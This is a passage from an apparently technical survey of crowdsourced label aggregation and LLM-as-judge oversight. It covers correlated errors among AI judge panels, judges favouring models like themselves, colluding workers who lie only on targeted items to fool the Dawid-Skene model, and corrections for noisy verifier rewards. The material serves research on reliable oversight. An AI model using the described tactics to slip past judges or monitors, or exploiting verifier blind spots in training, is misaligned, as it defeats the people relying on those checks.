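Some current projects use gold labels to start the estimation rather than to check the results. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene model to the output of two language models classifying how programmers had used AI. The study took its initial error rates from 400 human labels and added a mild preference for estimates in which the models were usually right. Such outside information is essential with only two labelers, because their agreement rate is a single number and cannot determine the reliability of both.

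### What the theorems guarantee

Karger and colleagues replaced EM with an algorithm that passes estimates back and forth between questions and workers. It estimates each question's answer by weighting workers' answers by how reliable the workers currently seem, then updates each worker's reliability based on how well the worker's other answers match the current estimates. A worker who keeps contradicting the estimates ends up with a negative weight. Unlike EM, the algorithm almost always reaches the same result from any random starting point, provided that the initial weights are positive on average, which is again the better-than-chance assumption. If the administrator knows that the crowd is worse than chance on average, reversing the final answers gives the same guarantee.

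The algorithm's advantage over majority voting is largest when workers differ widely in reliability. If q is again the average of (2p − 1)² over the workers, majority voting can need answers per question in proportion to 1/q², while the algorithm needs them in proportion to 1/q. If a tenth of the workers are perfect and the rest guess at random, q is 0.1, so majority voting needs on the order of ten times as many answers. This advantage requires each worker to answer enough questions, at least about 1/q, for the algorithm to identify the reliable workers. When there are too few answers per question and per worker, the algorithm does no better than majority voting.

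In *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016) calculated how fast the best possible method's error rate falls as workers are added. In the one-coin model, a worker with accuracy p contributes −log(2√(p(1 − p))) to the rate at which the error shrinks. Like the bits in a label, this contribution is the same for p and 1 − p and zero for a coin-tosser. With natural logarithms, it is 0.22 for Ana, 0.22 for Ben and 0.51 for Cal, so Cal contributes more than the other two together. Majority voting matches the best rate only if all the workers are equally accurate. Gao and colleagues also show that an administrator can reach the best rate without knowing the workers' accuracies in advance, as long as the estimates are good enough.

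Ghosh and colleagues come closest to testing the claim about liars and coin-tossers directly. They ask what accuracy does the most damage if a saboteur must keep to the same accuracy on every post, and find that it is 50 percent. Raters who reverse every vote are "quite useful" because the algorithm inverts their judgments, so a saboteur does better to vote at random. This result assumes the saboteur is equally accurate on every post, but a real one could choose which posts to lie about.

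The simulations covered sites with 100 users and 1,000 posts and sites with 1,000 users and 5,000 posts. In the larger case, the error rate fell to zero once the average of (2p − 1)² reached 0.3, which corresponds to raters who are each right about 77 percent of the time. But the simulated accuracies clustered around a common value, so almost none of the raters were inverted at that level. The runs are good evidence that the method works with little data, but they reveal little about how it performs when many raters are liars.

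### Results on real crowds

Karger and colleagues paid 28 workers on Mechanical Turk to answer 50 questions about which of two colors was closer to a third. The crowd's quality was low, with a q of about 0.175. Their algorithm began to beat majority voting at about eight answers per question, though the theory predicted five. In a separate check on ten such questions, with 210 answers to each, the majority answer always matched a standard measure of color distance. The better-than-chance assumption therefore held for this task, which most people can do by looking.

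Raykar and Yu compared majority voting with EM on four sets of crowdsourced labels for which they had the right answers. They also tested their own version of EM, which removes spammers as it goes.

| Task | Workers | Majority vote | EM | EM with spammers removed | Workers removed as spammers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling two blue birds apart | 39 | 76% | 90% | 91% | 11 |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 164 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 12 |
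| Putting two events in order | 76 | 94% | 94% | 94% | 3 |
| Judging whether a headline is positive or negative | 38 | 80% | 86% | 86% | 1 |

The gain was large on the birds, moderate on the headlines and close to zero on the other two tasks. The one bird labeler who had apparently swapped the two names can't account for a gain of 14 points. EM also gives less weight to workers who answer at random and corrects for workers who favor one of the answers. The results show that modeling the workers' errors can help a great deal on a confusing task, but they don't show how much of the help came from reversing any worker's answers.

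There is little evidence on how often real workers fall below chance. Raykar and Yu plot every worker's true sensitivity and specificity on these four tasks, but they don't count how many fall below the chance line. Such a count would be hard to interpret. In four of the six data sets they studied, the typical worker labeled 20 items or fewer, and someone guessing by coin toss on 20 items will get 7 or fewer right about 13 percent of the time. Many of the workers who look inverted over a short batch are probably unlucky guessers. In the website project that Ipeirotis describes, the useful but usually wrong rater was the chief executive, not a crowd worker.

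Systems also differ in whether they reverse inverted workers or discard them. EM and the algorithms of Karger, Ghosh and their colleagues reverse them. When Ghosh and colleagues weight votes by estimated accuracy, they keep every estimate a little away from 0 and 100 percent so that no rater gets unlimited influence. Raykar and Yu's method removes only workers whose Youden's index is close to zero, so it keeps the inverted ones. A company that sets a minimum score on gold labels would dismiss Cal before it dismissed a coin-tosser. Ipeirotis objects to such thresholds because they get imperfect but useful workers fired. He proposes paying each worker according to how many people with the same confusion matrix it would take to reach the required quality.

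There is still a reasonable case for discarding an inverted labeler's answers instead of reversing them, because reversal works only if the labeler keeps making the same error. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for training a classifier that assumes some fraction of labelers are perfect and assumes nothing about the rest. The method screens labelers with a few questions that an expert has answered, and trusts only those who match the expert. It needs one expert answer when 40 percent of the labelers are perfect, and at most 20 when 10 percent are. Screening loses whatever an inverted labeler knows, but it works however the bad labelers behave.

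People sometimes change how they label partway through a task. Raykar and Yu analyzed Irish news articles that 33 volunteers had marked as positive, negative or irrelevant. One volunteer got a low score from their method, and the researchers who had collected the labels recalled that "he changed his labeling strategy at least once during the process". Suppose Cal got only 10 percent of the first half of his list right because he was swapping yes and no, then realized his mistake and got 90 percent of the second half right. His accuracy over the whole list would be 50 percent. A model that gives each worker one confusion matrix would treat him as if he were guessing at random, although both halves of his work were informative.

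## Errors that comparison between labelers cannot expose

Comparing labelers with one another works when their mistakes are independent and each labeler's error rates stay constant, but either condition can fail. Labelers who learned from the same faulty manual will make the same mistakes, and an attacker can vary their error rates by choosing when to lie. In both cases, the labelers can agree as often as good labelers would while their combined answers are wrong.

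### A mistake that every labeler makes

Suppose a crowd is checking statements of fact, one of the statements is a popular myth, and everyone in the crowd believes it. Compare two possible worlds that are otherwise identical:

- The statement is false, and every labeler marks it true by mistake.
- The statement is true, and every labeler marks it true correctly.

If labelers all believe a myth, they will mark it true, just as they would in a world where it was true. The administrator sees the same answers in both worlds, so any method that uses only the answers must give the same result in both and be wrong in one of them. More labelers would not help if they believed the myth too. The same argument holds if labelers occasionally slip. If each labeler marks the statement true with probability 90 percent in both worlds, any given set of answers is as likely in one world as in the other.

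Sign ambiguity, or uncertainty about whether a whole crowd is right or inverted, is a milder version of this problem because it is a single question that a few gold labels can settle. With shared mistakes, that question has to be settled separately for every group of items on which the crowd might be wrong. If a myth affects 5 percent of the items, three randomly chosen gold labels will miss all of those items 86 percent of the time. It takes 59 gold labels to have a 95 percent chance of including even one affected item, and finding it does not identify the others.

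A mistake that only some labelers share can do even more damage, because the standard calculation treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy. Suppose Dan and Eve learned from the same faulty manual and always give identical answers, which are right 70 percent of the time. Fay works independently and is right 90 percent of the time, so she agrees with each of them on 66 percent of questions. The method that recovered the accuracies of Ana, Ben and Cal gives estimated accuracies of 100 percent for Dan and Eve and 66 percent for Fay. A vote weighted by these estimates always follows Dan and Eve, so it is right 70 percent of the time, while Fay alone would have been right 90 percent of the time.

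### How often AI judges err together

Developers often use language models as judges to mark other models' answers, and some take a majority vote of several judges to reduce mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such a panel gains from its size. The measure is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much as the panel's does:

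effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.6, so the panel would stay below three effective votes no matter how many similar judges were added.

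Nine judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs, and 9.1 percent of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02 percent expected for independent judges. The judges' majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8 percent, while the majority vote of independent judges would be expected to be right 94 percent of the time.

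The Dawid-Skene model scored 70.7 percent on these pairs, slightly worse than a plain majority vote. It helped noticeably on only one of four data sets, by 0.8 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation of their errors to 0.46.

Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority. But ambiguity cannot explain the whole result, because the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes on pairs where at least 80 percent of the people agreed. It had 2.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired responses where one is known to be better.

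Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on 400 RewardBench pairs.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
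| All of the above | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three most accurate judges came from different companies, yet all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing judges from different companies generally made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies, 0.40 between the Gemini models, and only 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight one.

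The number of effective votes is a poor guide to which panel to use. The panel with the fewest effective votes had the most accurate majority because its members made few mistakes. Its low number does mean that unanimity among these three judges adds little to the verdict of any one of them. Hossain and colleagues also found that a low correlation can be misleading. When they concentrated errors in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable.

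In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that accuracy and shared error rose together, in an earlier and larger sample of 130 language models answering multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers measured agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce by chance. Among models of similar ability from different developers, this excess agreement was higher for more capable models. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to be the main cause. Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause either, though they found that one common kind of fine-tuning, applied to small models, did not produce the effect.

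Shared mistakes also affect the marks that judges give, because a judge that makes the same mistake as a model will tend to mark it correct. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models and, after controlling for accuracy, found that every judge gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled its own. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

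All three studies needed known answers to establish that the models shared errors. Without them, the nine judges' 29 unanimous mistakes would have looked like the other 290 unanimous verdicts. On the pairs that every judge got wrong, 51 percent of the judges' answers were "contradiction", although that was the correct answer for only 16.5 percent of all the pairs. An administrator could notice that bias and allow for it by using gold labels, but not by only comparing the judges with each other.

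### Attackers who reverse some of their answers

Attackers can also hide from comparison by varying what they do. Suppose a labeler would be right with probability p but deliberately reverses each answer with probability q, choosing at random. The labeler is now right with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. The labeler's margin, originally 2p − 1, becomes

(2p − 1)(1 − 2q)

Reversing each answer with probability q multiplies the original margin by 1 − 2q. If q is 1, only the margin's sign changes, so an administrator who has identified the labeler can recover everything by reversing the answers again. If q is one half, the margin is zero and nothing can be recovered. Random reversal is therefore more harmful than constant reversal, which agrees with Ghosh and colleagues' finding that a saboteur does best with an accuracy of 50 percent.

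The conclusion changes if the administrator cannot tell which labelers are attackers. Engineers face this problem with networks of cheap sensors that detect, for example, whether a radio channel is in use. Each sensor sends a yes or no to a fusion center, the computer that combines the reports. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, assume that an attacker controls a share α of the sensors. The center is given α but cannot tell which sensors the attacker controls, so all reports look alike to it, and the average margin is multiplied by 1 − 2αq.

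The next table compares the two situations when each sensor is right 80 percent of the time before any tampering and the attacker controls 30 percent of the sensors. It measures the evidence in an average report by the squared margin, which is roughly proportional to the number of bits.

| How often the attacker's sensors reverse their reports | Evidence per report if the center cannot identify them | Evidence per report if it can |
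|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Half the time | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Always | 0.06 | 0.36 |

Constant reversal does the most damage in the middle column and none in the last. A constant liar is therefore less harmful than a random one only after someone has identified the liar. Until then, the constant liar is more harmful, because its reports cancel honest ones, while random reports only dilute them.

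When α reaches 1/(2q), the average margin is zero and the center is "blind", meaning that it can do no better than it would without any reports. Attackers who always reverse need half of the sensors to achieve this, and attackers who reverse at random half the time need all of them. An attacker who controls more than half of the sensors does better by reversing less often. If 80 percent of the sensors always reversed their reports, a center that knew this could invert the reports and use them. If the same sensors reversed only 62.5 percent of the time, the center would be blind. Kailkhura and colleagues show that in a large network, reducing the reversal rate in this way is the best strategy for an attacker who controls more than half of the sensors, and always reversing is best for one who controls less than half.

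A center can do better by learning which sensors send false reports. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes a defense in which the center knows the statistical pattern of honest reports and isolates sensors that deviate from it. The center can then reach correct decisions even when more than half the sensors are dishonest. *Consensus based Detection in the Presence of Data Falsification Attacks* (2015) uses the dishonest sensors' data instead of discarding it. Each sensor identifies its dishonest neighbors, estimates how they distort their reports, and weights those reports accordingly. As with an inverted labeler, this works only if a dishonest sensor's behavior stays the same long enough for others to learn it.

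### Lying only on the items that matter

An attacker who picks the right items can lie rarely and still control the result. Suppose a worker answers 95 percent of the items correctly and lies on the 5 percent the attacker cares about. Because the worker's overall accuracy is 95 percent, the best weighted vote gives each answer a weight of 2.9, compared with 1.4 for a worker who is right 80 percent of the time and 0.4 for one who is right 60 percent of the time. On the targeted items, the attacker's worker can outvote two honest workers with 80 percent accuracy or seven with 60 percent accuracy.

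Every answer this worker gives on the targeted items is false, so the right weight for those answers would be negative and infinite. But an administrator who keeps one confusion matrix per worker cannot record this, because the matrix is the same as that of an honest worker who makes a random slip on one item in twenty. Gold labels don't easily separate the two either. On 20 randomly chosen gold labels, each worker has a 36 percent chance of making no mistakes, and an administrator would expect a single mistake from a good worker.

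Collusion makes the problem worse. Three such workers who lie on the same items have a combined weight of 8.8, enough to outvote 21 honest workers who are each 60 percent accurate. If the liars win the vote, the method counts their lies as correct answers, so its estimate of their accuracy rises toward 100 percent while its estimate for the honest workers who disagreed falls.

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, built an attack of this kind against the Dawid-Skene model. The attacker tries to maximize the number of final answers that change, plus a bonus for each malicious worker's estimated sensitivity and specificity. The program starts with a trial set of malicious labels, runs the Dawid-Skene estimation, adjusts the labels to raise the attacker's score, and repeats. In the resulting strategy, the malicious workers agree with everyone else on items they have little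 chance of overturning. The model therefore rates them as reliable and gives their labels more weight on the close items.

The researchers added malicious workers to three sets of real crowdsourced labels. In one, 64 workers had judged whether people in photographs were smiling with real enjoyment. When malicious workers made up 27 percent of the crowd, they changed the final answer on nearly half of the 2,134 photographs. Just two malicious workers could change more than 10 percent of the answers by labeling 250 photographs each. Workers who answered at random had little effect. Workers who always contradicted the apparent truth also had little effect, because the model quickly gave them very low reliability estimates.

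The attack was much weaker on a set of 1,000 tweets that workers had marked as positive or negative, changing at most about 2 percent of the answers. The photographs had more close votes to overturn because each had only about eight honest labels, compared with 20 for each tweet, and because smiles are probably harder to judge. The experiments also assumed that the attacker knew all the honest workers' labels, and they counted changed answers, not wrong ones. They are best read as a measure of how many answers a well-informed attacker could change in a data set with few labels per item.

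### Defenses against colluding workers

One response is to look for workers whose answers don't fit the crowd's. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, penalize workers whenever an item receives conflicting answers. The workers who said yes split one penalty point equally, and those who said no split another. If nine people say yes and one says no, each of the nine receives a ninth of a point and the dissenter receives a whole point. The method treats workers with high average penalties as suspect.

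Colluding attackers can sometimes escape this version completely. In a stricter version, one worker on each side of a conflict takes the whole penalty point, and the algorithm chooses these workers to spread the penalties as evenly as possible. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that this limits how many answers attackers can corrupt, even if they know all the honest labels. On five real data sets, removing up to ten suspected workers improved the accuracy of six standard methods by 9.8 percent on average. However, the penalties also fall on a worker who always lies, whose answers would have been useful if reversed.

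The method needs an honest majority, and any method that uses only the answers needs some such requirement. Suppose that each perfectly accurate worker is matched by one attacker, who labels the same items and gives the opposite answers. The two groups are then mirror images, and nothing in the data shows which is honest.

The method in Kleindessner and Awasthi's *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (2018) tolerates almost half of the workers colluding perfectly and choosing which items to lie about. It assumes that each honest worker errs at a fixed rate below one half, whatever the item. When two workers tend to err on the same items, their agreement rate contains an extra term, the covariance of their errors. This term is zero for any pair that includes an honest worker. The algorithm searches for a set of error rates under which enough workers have no such term with anyone. With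 n workers, it needs at least n/2 + 2 honest ones, so a crowd of 100 can include 48 attackers. The paper also gives an example in which exactly half of the workers are honest and two contradictory explanations fit the agreement rates equally well.

An administrator needs outside information to tolerate a dishonest majority. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, sort workers into two groups by the pattern of their agreement rates, then use one trusted worker to tell which group is honest. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) has the person who wants the labels judge some of the items too. How much that person must judge depends on the share of reliable workers and the accuracy required, and does not grow with the size of the crowd.

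| Defense | Honest workers needed | Outside information |
|---|---|---|
| Jagabathula and colleagues | A majority | None |
| Kleindessner and Awasthi | 52 in a crowd of 100 | None |
| Traganitis and Giannakis | In principle, 5 in a crowd of 100 on yes-or-no questions | One trusted worker |
| *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* | Any fixed share | Some judgments by the requester |

These guarantees are not directly comparable, because they allow attackers different powers. Traganitis and Giannakis assume that attackers do not see the honest workers' answers, whereas the attackers in Miao and colleagues' work do see them. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* allows attackers to know exactly how the reliable workers behave. But the guarantees for all four defenses assume that honest workers err independently, so they cover collusion among dishonest workers but not a mistake that the honest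 workers share.

### Random and malicious noise in learning theory

A constant liar is as useful as a truth-teller, which may seem to conflict with learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data a learner needs. Learning theory treats random classification noise, a model introduced by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, as fairly easy to overcome. Deliberate errors, which Michael Kearns and Ming Li analyzed as malicious noise, are far harder.

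Under random classification noise, each label flips with probability η, below one half. Suppose a learner is considering a rule that is wrong on a share R of the items. The rule disagrees with a noisy label if the rule is right and the label has flipped, or if the rule is wrong and the label has not. The expected share of disagreements is therefore

η(1 − R) + (1 − η)R = η + (1 − 2η)R

A rule with more real errors always has more expected disagreements, so the best rule still has the fewest. Diochnos describes this as random noise preserving the ordering of the rules. The noise multiplies the differences between rules by 1 − 2η, the same factor by which random reversal shrinks a labeler's margin. The learner therefore needs more data, but with enough data it will find the best rule.

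A malicious adversary also acts on a share η of the examples, but may replace both the item and its label. Suppose η is 5 percent and two rules disagree only on one type of item, which makes up 5.3 percent of the total. Honest examples of this type are 95 percent of 5.3 percent, or 5 percent of the data. The adversary can use its own 5 percent to add items of the same type with the opposite label. The labels on these items are then split evenly between the two rules, whichever rule is true, so the learner cannot work out which to choose, however much data it has. Diochnos calls this way of proving learning impossible the method of induced distributions. It has the same structure as the proof about the popular myth, since in both cases two different truths produce identical data.

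This result depends on the adversary being able to choose the items. If it can only change labels, and its opportunities arrive at random, it can falsify only about 5 percent of the labels on any type of item, and the other 95 percent still support the true rule. Diochnos shows that a learner who picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels then needs no more data than under random noise. The worker who lies on a chosen 5 percent of items is more dangerous than this adversary, because all of the worker's labels on those items can be false.

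The constant liar fits the formula for random noise with η equal to 1. The expected share of disagreements becomes 1 − R, which exactly reverses the ordering of the rules, so a learner who knows about the liar can pick the rule that disagrees with the labels most often. A malicious adversary could also lie constantly, but would gain nothing against such a learner. The theorems on malicious noise describe the adversary strategy that is worst for the learner, and constant lying is one of the easiest strategies to undo.

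## Correcting labels once the error rates are known

A developer who has measured an overseer's error rates can correct for them without comparing the overseer with anyone else. This is easiest for an overall figure, such as the share of a model's answers that are right. Correcting a model's training labels is harder, because the error rates show how many labels are wrong but not which ones.

### Correcting a pass rate

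Suppose an AI judge marks a model's answers as right or wrong. It passes most of the right answers and, by mistake, some of the wrong ones. If θ is the true share of right answers, the share that the judge passes is on average

pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / J

where J is Youden's index, or sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Rogan and Gladen introduced this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

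For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 has a J of 0.5. If it passes 70 percent of the answers, the corrected rate is (0.7 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.5, or 60 percent. An inverted judge with a sensitivity of 0.1 and a specificity of 0.2 has a J of −0.7. If it passes 38 percent of the same answers, the corrected rate is (0.38 + 0.2 − 1) / (−0.7), which is also 60 percent.

Dividing by J multiplies the chance variation in the pass rate by 1/|J|, which is 2 for the first judge and about 1.4 for the inverted one. The inverted judge therefore gives the more precise estimate, even though it is wrong about 86 percent of these answers and the first judge is wrong about only 22 percent.

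In practice, the developer has to estimate the error rates from gold labels, which adds uncertainty. The next table gives the standard error of the estimate, in percentage points, when each judge marks 1,000 answers. The 200 gold labels are split evenly between right and wrong answers in the second row and cover a random sample of answers in the last two rows.

| Method | Judge with a J of 0.5 | Inverted judge with a J of −0.7 |
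|---|---|---|
| Corrected rate, error rates known exactly | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Corrected rate, error rates estimated from 200 gold labels | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference with 200 gold labels | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 200 gold labels and no judge | 3.5 | 3.5 |

With estimated error rates, both judges do worse than no judge at all. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when a judge is worth using with this formula. To be worth using, a judge that is equally good at recognizing right and wrong answers must be right more than about 85 percent of the time, even with unlimited judged answers. None of the seven AI judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark in which people vote for the better of two responses, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

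Prediction-powered inference uses the gold labels more efficiently. It starts from the share of right answers in the gold-labeled sample and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = share right in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the sample)

If the judge passes more of the other answers than of the sample, the sample was probably worse than average, so the estimate should rise. The original method set the weight λ to 1, while a refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the most precise estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives this weight as approximately θ(1 − θ)J / p(1 − p), where p is the judge's pass rate. The weight is 0.57 for the first judge above and −0.71 for the inverted one, so the method reverses an inverted judge without a special rule. When J is zero, the weight is also zero,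 and the estimate uses only the gold labels.

The older formula is useful when the developer collected the gold labels on answers that are easier or harder than the ones to be evaluated. Suppose 50 percent of the gold-labeled answers are right, and 60 percent of the answers to be evaluated are. With the first judge and a λ of 1, prediction-powered inference gives 55 percent, because it assumes that both sets have the same share of right answers. The older formula gives the correct 60 percent, because it requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

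### Judges whose error rates change

Lee and colleagues tested the formula on six models from Chatbot Arena. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, took a tenth of the human votes as gold labels, and checked the results against the rest. Over 100 random splits of the data, the correction brought the average error in each model's win rate close to zero. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true rate 95 to 99 percent of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to rank models of similar quality.

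Fiedler shows what can happen when a developer measures a judge's error rates once and applies them to several models. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 against 0.38 for Qwen's.

| Estimate | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points |
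|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 |
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 |
| PPI++ with separate gold labels for each model | 14.9 |

The correction with shared error rates made the mistake worse, and its confidence interval ruled out any lead for Gemma. Measuring the older formula's error rates separately for each model helped little, because the interval then ran from −64 to 53 points. The 95 percent interval for the judge's J on Gemma's answers was −0.06 to 0.25, so the gold labels did not show whether the judge was better or worse than chance on those answers.

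These methods also assume that every answer has one correct mark. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that people can reasonably disagree about qualities such as helpfulness or toxicity. Forcing each person to choose one option hides when they would accept either. In a test with five commercial models rating toxicity, the judge selected by standard validation performed 34 percent worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for ambiguity. For such questions, a measured error rate partly reflects how people resolve the ambiguity, and correcting for that error rate may only bring the judge closer to an arbitrary choice.

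### Losses that cancel the errors

During training, a model's loss is a number that measures how far its prediction is from the label. Natarajan and colleagues showed in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013) how to change the loss so that class-dependent errors cancel on average. Let L(yes) be the model's loss on an item if the right answer is yes, and L(no) its loss if the right answer is no. The corrected loss is

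- [specificity × L(yes) − (1 − sensitivity) × L(no)] / J if the label is yes
- [sensitivity × L(no) − (1 − specificity) × L(yes)] / J if the label is no

For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, a yes gives 1.2 L(yes) − 0.2 L(no), and a no gives 1.8 L(no) − 0.8 L(yes). When the right answer is yes, the judge says yes 90 percent of the time, so the average is

0.9 × [1.2 L(yes) − 0.2 L(no)] + 0.1 × [1.8 L(no) − 0.8 L(yes)] = L(yes)

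On average, the corrected loss is L(yes) for items whose right answer is yes and L(no) for items whose right answer is no. These are the losses the model would have received from correct labels. With enough data, a model trained on the corrected loss should therefore learn the same thing as one trained on correct labels.

The theory assumes that J is positive, but the algebra works for any J except zero. For the inverted judge, a yes gives 1.29 L(no) − 0.29 L(yes), so it counts mainly as a no in training.

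The minus signs can cause trouble in a flexible model. Under the standard logarithmic loss, L(no) grows without limit as the model becomes certain of yes, so a model that memorizes a label of yes can make the corrected loss on that item arbitrarily negative. The errors cancel only when averaged across many similar items, which doesn't happen if the model memorizes each item separately.

Patrini and colleagues extended the method to more than two classes in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2017). Their backward correction multiplies the losses for the different classes by the inverse of the labeler's confusion matrix. With two classes, this gives the formula above. Their forward correction adjusts the model's predictions and leaves the labels unchanged. If the model gives an answer a 50 percent chance of being right, the predicted chance that the first judge passes it is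 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 65 percent. Training compares this figure with the judge's verdict. Forward correction doesn't require inverting the matrix, and its loss can't fall below zero.

Both corrections need the confusion matrix, which the developer can estimate from gold labels. Developers without gold labels often look for anchor points, which are items that almost certainly belong to one class. They train a model to predict the judge's labels, then find the items for which it predicts each label most confidently. If the model predicts that the judge will pass the clearest right answers 90 percent of the time and the clearest wrong ones 40 percent of the time, the judge's sensitivity is about 0.9 and its specificity about 0.6.

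Anchor points give the wrong error rates if the labeler is inverted. The inverted judge passes 80 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones, so the items most likely to pass are wrong answers. A developer who assumed they were right answers would estimate a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. J would appear to be 0.7 instead of −0.7, and the correction would train the model to give wrong answers. This is the same sign ambiguity as before, and a few gold labels would resolve it.

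### Errors that depend on the item

The corrected loss is right on average over all items with the same true answer. This is enough if the errors are random among those items, but not if a feature of the model's input predicts them.

The marker who fails every essay under 1,000 words and marks the others correctly has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 1, so the formula gives a loss of L(no) for a fail and 1.43 L(yes) − 0.43 L(no) for a pass. Since 70 percent of good essays pass, these losses average to L(yes) across the good essays if the model gives them all the same prediction. But a model that has access to length can give short and long essays different predictions. Every short essay has a loss of L(no), so the model learns to fail short essays, just as it would without the correction. The marker already judged the long essays correctly, so for them the correction only adds an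 unnecessary push toward certainty. The formula works for the strict marker, who has the same confusion matrix, because that marker passes some good essays of every kind and fails others. A separate matrix for each length would not help with the marker who judges by length, because J is zero among the short essays and the formula would divide by zero.

Developers can sometimes find the features that predict an overseer's errors by testing the overseer directly. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests programs that mark mathematical answers. It rewrites a correct answer in an equivalent form, so any rejection is certainly an error and no person has to judge the case. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that four configurations of widely used verifiers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same rewrites. In one configuration, whitespace and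 punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures on answers that it should have handled. A programmer can fix such an error in the verifier, which is better than correcting for it during training.

### Correcting rewards

Reinforcement learning uses a verifier's verdicts as rewards, usually 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for one that fails. The backward correction replaces each reward with

(reward − false-positive rate) / J

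where the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that pass. For the judge with a J of 0.5, a pass becomes 1.2 and a fail becomes −0.8. These average to 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. For the inverted judge, a pass becomes −0.29 and a fail becomes 1.14.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derived a backward and a forward correction for this setting. The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, e, which is the share of right answers that fail. To see why one rate can be enough, suppose each answer that passes gets a weight of e and each that fails gets −(1 − e). The weights then average to zero for right answers and −J for wrong ones, where J is 1 minus the sum of the false-negative and false-positive rates. If J is positive, training on these weights pushes the policy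 away from wrong answers, whatever the false-positive rate.

To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking about 10 percent of the rejections was enough. When the verifier wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. The errors in that test depended on the item, so a correction can still help when they do. With real verifiers, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

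El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues applied the backward correction to group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training favors those whose reward is above the group's average. They measured each reward model's error rates on about 1,500 labeled answers, half of which they had made wrong by changing the numbers. The next table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, after training with a variant that skips one of GRPO's scaling steps.

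| Trained model | Errors in the reward | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
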